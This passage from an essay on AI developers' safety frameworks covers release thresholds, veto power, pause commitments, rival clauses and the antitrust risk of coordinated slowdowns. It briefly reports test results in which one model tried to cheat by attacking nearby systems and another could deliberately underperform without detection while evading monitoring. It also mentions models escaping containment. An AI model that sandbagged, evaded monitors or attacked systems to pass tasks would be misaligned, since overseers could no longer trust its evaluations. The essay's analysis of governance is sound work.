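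The limit also needs a safety margin, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. For this reason, OpenAI's framework treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Suppose that danger begins at 100 points and that better methods add 2 points a month. A developer that retests an API model every three months needs a margin of 6 points. If it publishes the weights instead, it cannot restrict them later, so the margin has to last until equally capable open models exist anyway. If that takes a year, the margin is 24 points, and the developer should not publish the weights of a model that scores above 76.

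Somebody must also have the power to block a release. If three reviewers each have that power and a 30% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%, provided they judge independently. If they all read the same summary from the same team, that chance could be close to 30%. More vetoes help only if the reviewers have different evidence and different interests.

The rules should make it easier to stop than to proceed. One engineer on duty should be able to stop a training run, because an unnecessary stop does little harm. Publishing weights should require several people to agree, including some whose pay and careers do not depend on the release.

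A promise to reverse a step is unreliable if nobody has practised reversing it. OpenAI took a useful precaution by designing its system for stopping research jobs so that the models' output also stops if the system itself becomes unavailable. Drills should cover failures of the stopping system as well as normal operation. Developers cannot recall an openly released model, so they can only practise warning people and working with hosting companies.

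Finally, each promise needs a date for review. Meta plans to review its framework at least once a year, which may be too slow. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it suspected that another was Critical.

The table applies these ideas to each stage.

| Stage | Options left | Evidence needed to go on | Who decides | What to promise beforehand |
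|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Roll back, change the data, start again | Regular checkpoint tests with no sign of a Critical ability | Research leaders, but any engineer on duty can stop the run | Test dates and results that will stop the run |
| Post-training | Stop, retrain, roll back or discard | A written safety case, a tested shutdown and good behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Heads of research and safety, each with a veto | No restart until someone has explained the fault or contained it |
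| Internal deployment | Cut permissions, withdraw the model, audit its work | Replays of real work and proof that monitors catch planted faults | A safety group outside the team that wants the model | Size of the first trial, records to keep and triggers for withdrawal |
| API release | Restrict, restore an older model or end the service | Results from staff use, outside testing and attacks on the safeguards | Company leaders, with a board committee that can refuse | Triggers for each correction, contract rights and fallbacks for customers |
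| Open-weight release | Warn users, publish a correction, ask hosts for help | A deliberately dangerous version that stays well below the threshold, and experience from an API release | The board and outside reviewers, all of whom must agree | A level above which the developer will not publish, whatever rivals do |

### Which promises events have tested

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rule for Critical models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

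OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted its large RL run four days before the announcement, and it released Astra two days after it.

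OpenAI followed the purpose of its halt rule better than the wording, so whether it kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The rule was to halt development until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI immediately imposed stricter controls and stopped the work that fell short, so it can reasonably claim to have complied. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all work on Astra until it had a complete standard for Critical models. The rule also never applied to a model that OpenAI had officially rated Critical, because the rating and the approval came on the same day.

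The evidence for the safeguards was substantial but incomplete. In tests of attempts to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible tasks with opportunities to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A threshold based on test scores is therefore less reliable for such a model.

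In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It missed that expectation and was still planning the revision on 18 August. A finished standard would have made the decision to release Astra much easier to judge.

The people who can refuse a release have sometimes used that power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee. He said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is further evidence that OpenAI will hold a model back. OpenAI also withdrew its long-running model from staff before it had announced the November reviews. A company can therefore act well without an earlier promise, though outsiders have less reason to expect it.

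Anthropic never publicly invoked its promise to delete weights, and its promise to pause was not clearly tested before the company dropped it. In May 2025 it kept a related promise by releasing Claude Opus 4 with the protections for its third safety level, although it was not certain the model needed them. It also met the roadmap goal on jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged this itself by comparing its system with the results of its own bounty programme.

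More recent tests are harder to judge. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that at the end of that month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei's essay describes the company's steps towards slower development as voluntary, which means Anthropic can also decide when to end them.

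### Rules made too early and thresholds found too late

One objection is that developers have to write the rules when they know least. For example, the first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a major risk, and the 2025 version removed it. By 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included harmful manipulation again, but the company was still early in working out how to assess it.

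The framework also gave too little weight to a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, which is what went wrong in 2026. It listed this ability as a subject for research but set no threshold for it. After the July break-in, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed list of dangers, but a much weaker one against deciding in advance who can stop a run, how long staff may investigate before they must pause it, or when the next review will take place. Those rules work even for dangers nobody predicted. A developer can also promise to apply its strictest existing rule to any serious new danger until it has written a better one.

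A second problem is that a developer may find out about a threshold only after a model has crossed it. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after testing the existing model for a few days, so some training had already taken place under weaker security than a Critical model needed.

Earlier warning levels can reduce this delay. If a developer needs three months to build a safeguard and a model's score rises by 5 points a month, work on the safeguard should begin at least 15 points below the threshold. OpenAI's framework requires staff to start work when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Developers can also reduce the delay by acting when they cannot rule out danger, as OpenAI did with Astra, instead of waiting for proof. Neither method would catch a sudden jump in ability, so every frontier run needs better basic security than the last model seemed to require.

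### Promises rewritten under pressure

A company can change a voluntary promise just when it becomes hard to keep. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its policy to narrow the group of employees that its third-level security had to protect against. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that level. Five later versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

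Revising a commitment can be good. Some of Anthropic's 2026 changes gave outsiders more power, and a company that never revised its policy would be stuck with its early mistakes. Whether a change is good depends on its timing and direction, since a rule has not restrained anyone if the company relaxes it a week before it would bind.

Developers could apply stricter rules immediately and looser rules only to models whose training has not yet begun. They could also require a trust or outside reviewer to approve any loosening. Anthropic (2026) publishes a marked-up comparison of each new version of its rules with the last, which makes changes easy to find but does not prevent them.

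California law adds some pressure by requiring large developers to follow their published safety plans. They may change a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly, though it can still do so openly.

### When a rival releases first

The hardest objection is about competition. If a careful developer withholds a model and a careless one releases a similar model, the public may face the same danger, and the careful developer may lose the money and influence it could have used to reduce that danger.

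OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These conditions are better than an unwritten exception, because outsiders can see when OpenAI uses the clause. But they still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on some scale and a rival releases a model with safeguards rated 30. OpenAI could go down to 31 and still be more careful than the rival. If every other developer had the same clause, all of them could end up just above the least careful one.

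The condition about overall risk should prevent much of this, if OpenAI takes it seriously. A second dangerous model usually adds risk, since it may be cheaper, better at certain tasks or available to people the first company has blocked. But OpenAI decides whether the condition is met, and it does so when it has a strong reason to say yes.

Google DeepMind's position is less precise. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic made much the same argument for version 3.0 of its own framework.

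Clauses that let a developer relax safeguards because of a rival make more sense for steps that the developer can reverse. If OpenAI relaxes an API filter because of a rival's model and the rival later withdraws it, OpenAI can tighten the filter again the same day, but it could not take back published weights. A developer should therefore exclude open-weight release from any such clause. It should also exclude training a Critical model without adequate containment, because a rival's carelessness does not make that training safer.

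How much a developer loses by pausing alone also depends on how long it pauses. A developer with a three-month lead can pause for two weeks and keep most of that lead, but a six-month pause would put it behind. Fear of rivals is therefore a weak reason to refuse a short pause to repair a known fault, though it is a serious reason to want a common rule for long pauses.

### Pacing together

By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for common rules to slow development when safety measures fall behind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures that change incentives and make companies easier to monitor. It leaves the details for later.

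Amodei's November essay sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its October roadmap argued that rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. This follows from the stages described above, since a rule about release does not slow a model that a company uses only internally.

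Joint action carries a legal risk. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among the largest AI developers to delay their products could look like one, because customers would have fewer new models to choose from and the companies could keep charging for old ones. Smaller rivals might also suspect the leaders of using safety as an excuse to protect their market position.

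Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and held that such an argument should be made to Congress. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

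The comparison is inexact because the engineers restricted bidding on all work, safe or not, whereas developers could agree on a narrow technical standard, such as pausing a training run after a model escapes until someone closes the gap it escaped through. Courts often accept shared safety standards that leave companies free to compete in other ways. An agreement on release dates or the total amount of training would be much harder to defend.

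Companies have legally safer ways to reach a similar result. They can generally lobby together for a law that applies to all of them, and obeying it would not be a private agreement. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular plan. Each can also publish its own conditions for pausing and decide separately whether to follow them, although coordinating those decisions in private would bring back the legal risk.

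Any joint pause would also need verification, because a company could gain by continuing to train in secret. The outside assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November might help. OpenAI's plan for them includes procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. If several companies admitted assessors on similar terms, each could have some assurance that the others had stopped. This arrangement would not cover a developer that refused to take part, and if that developer published its weights, the companies that had paused could not reverse the release.
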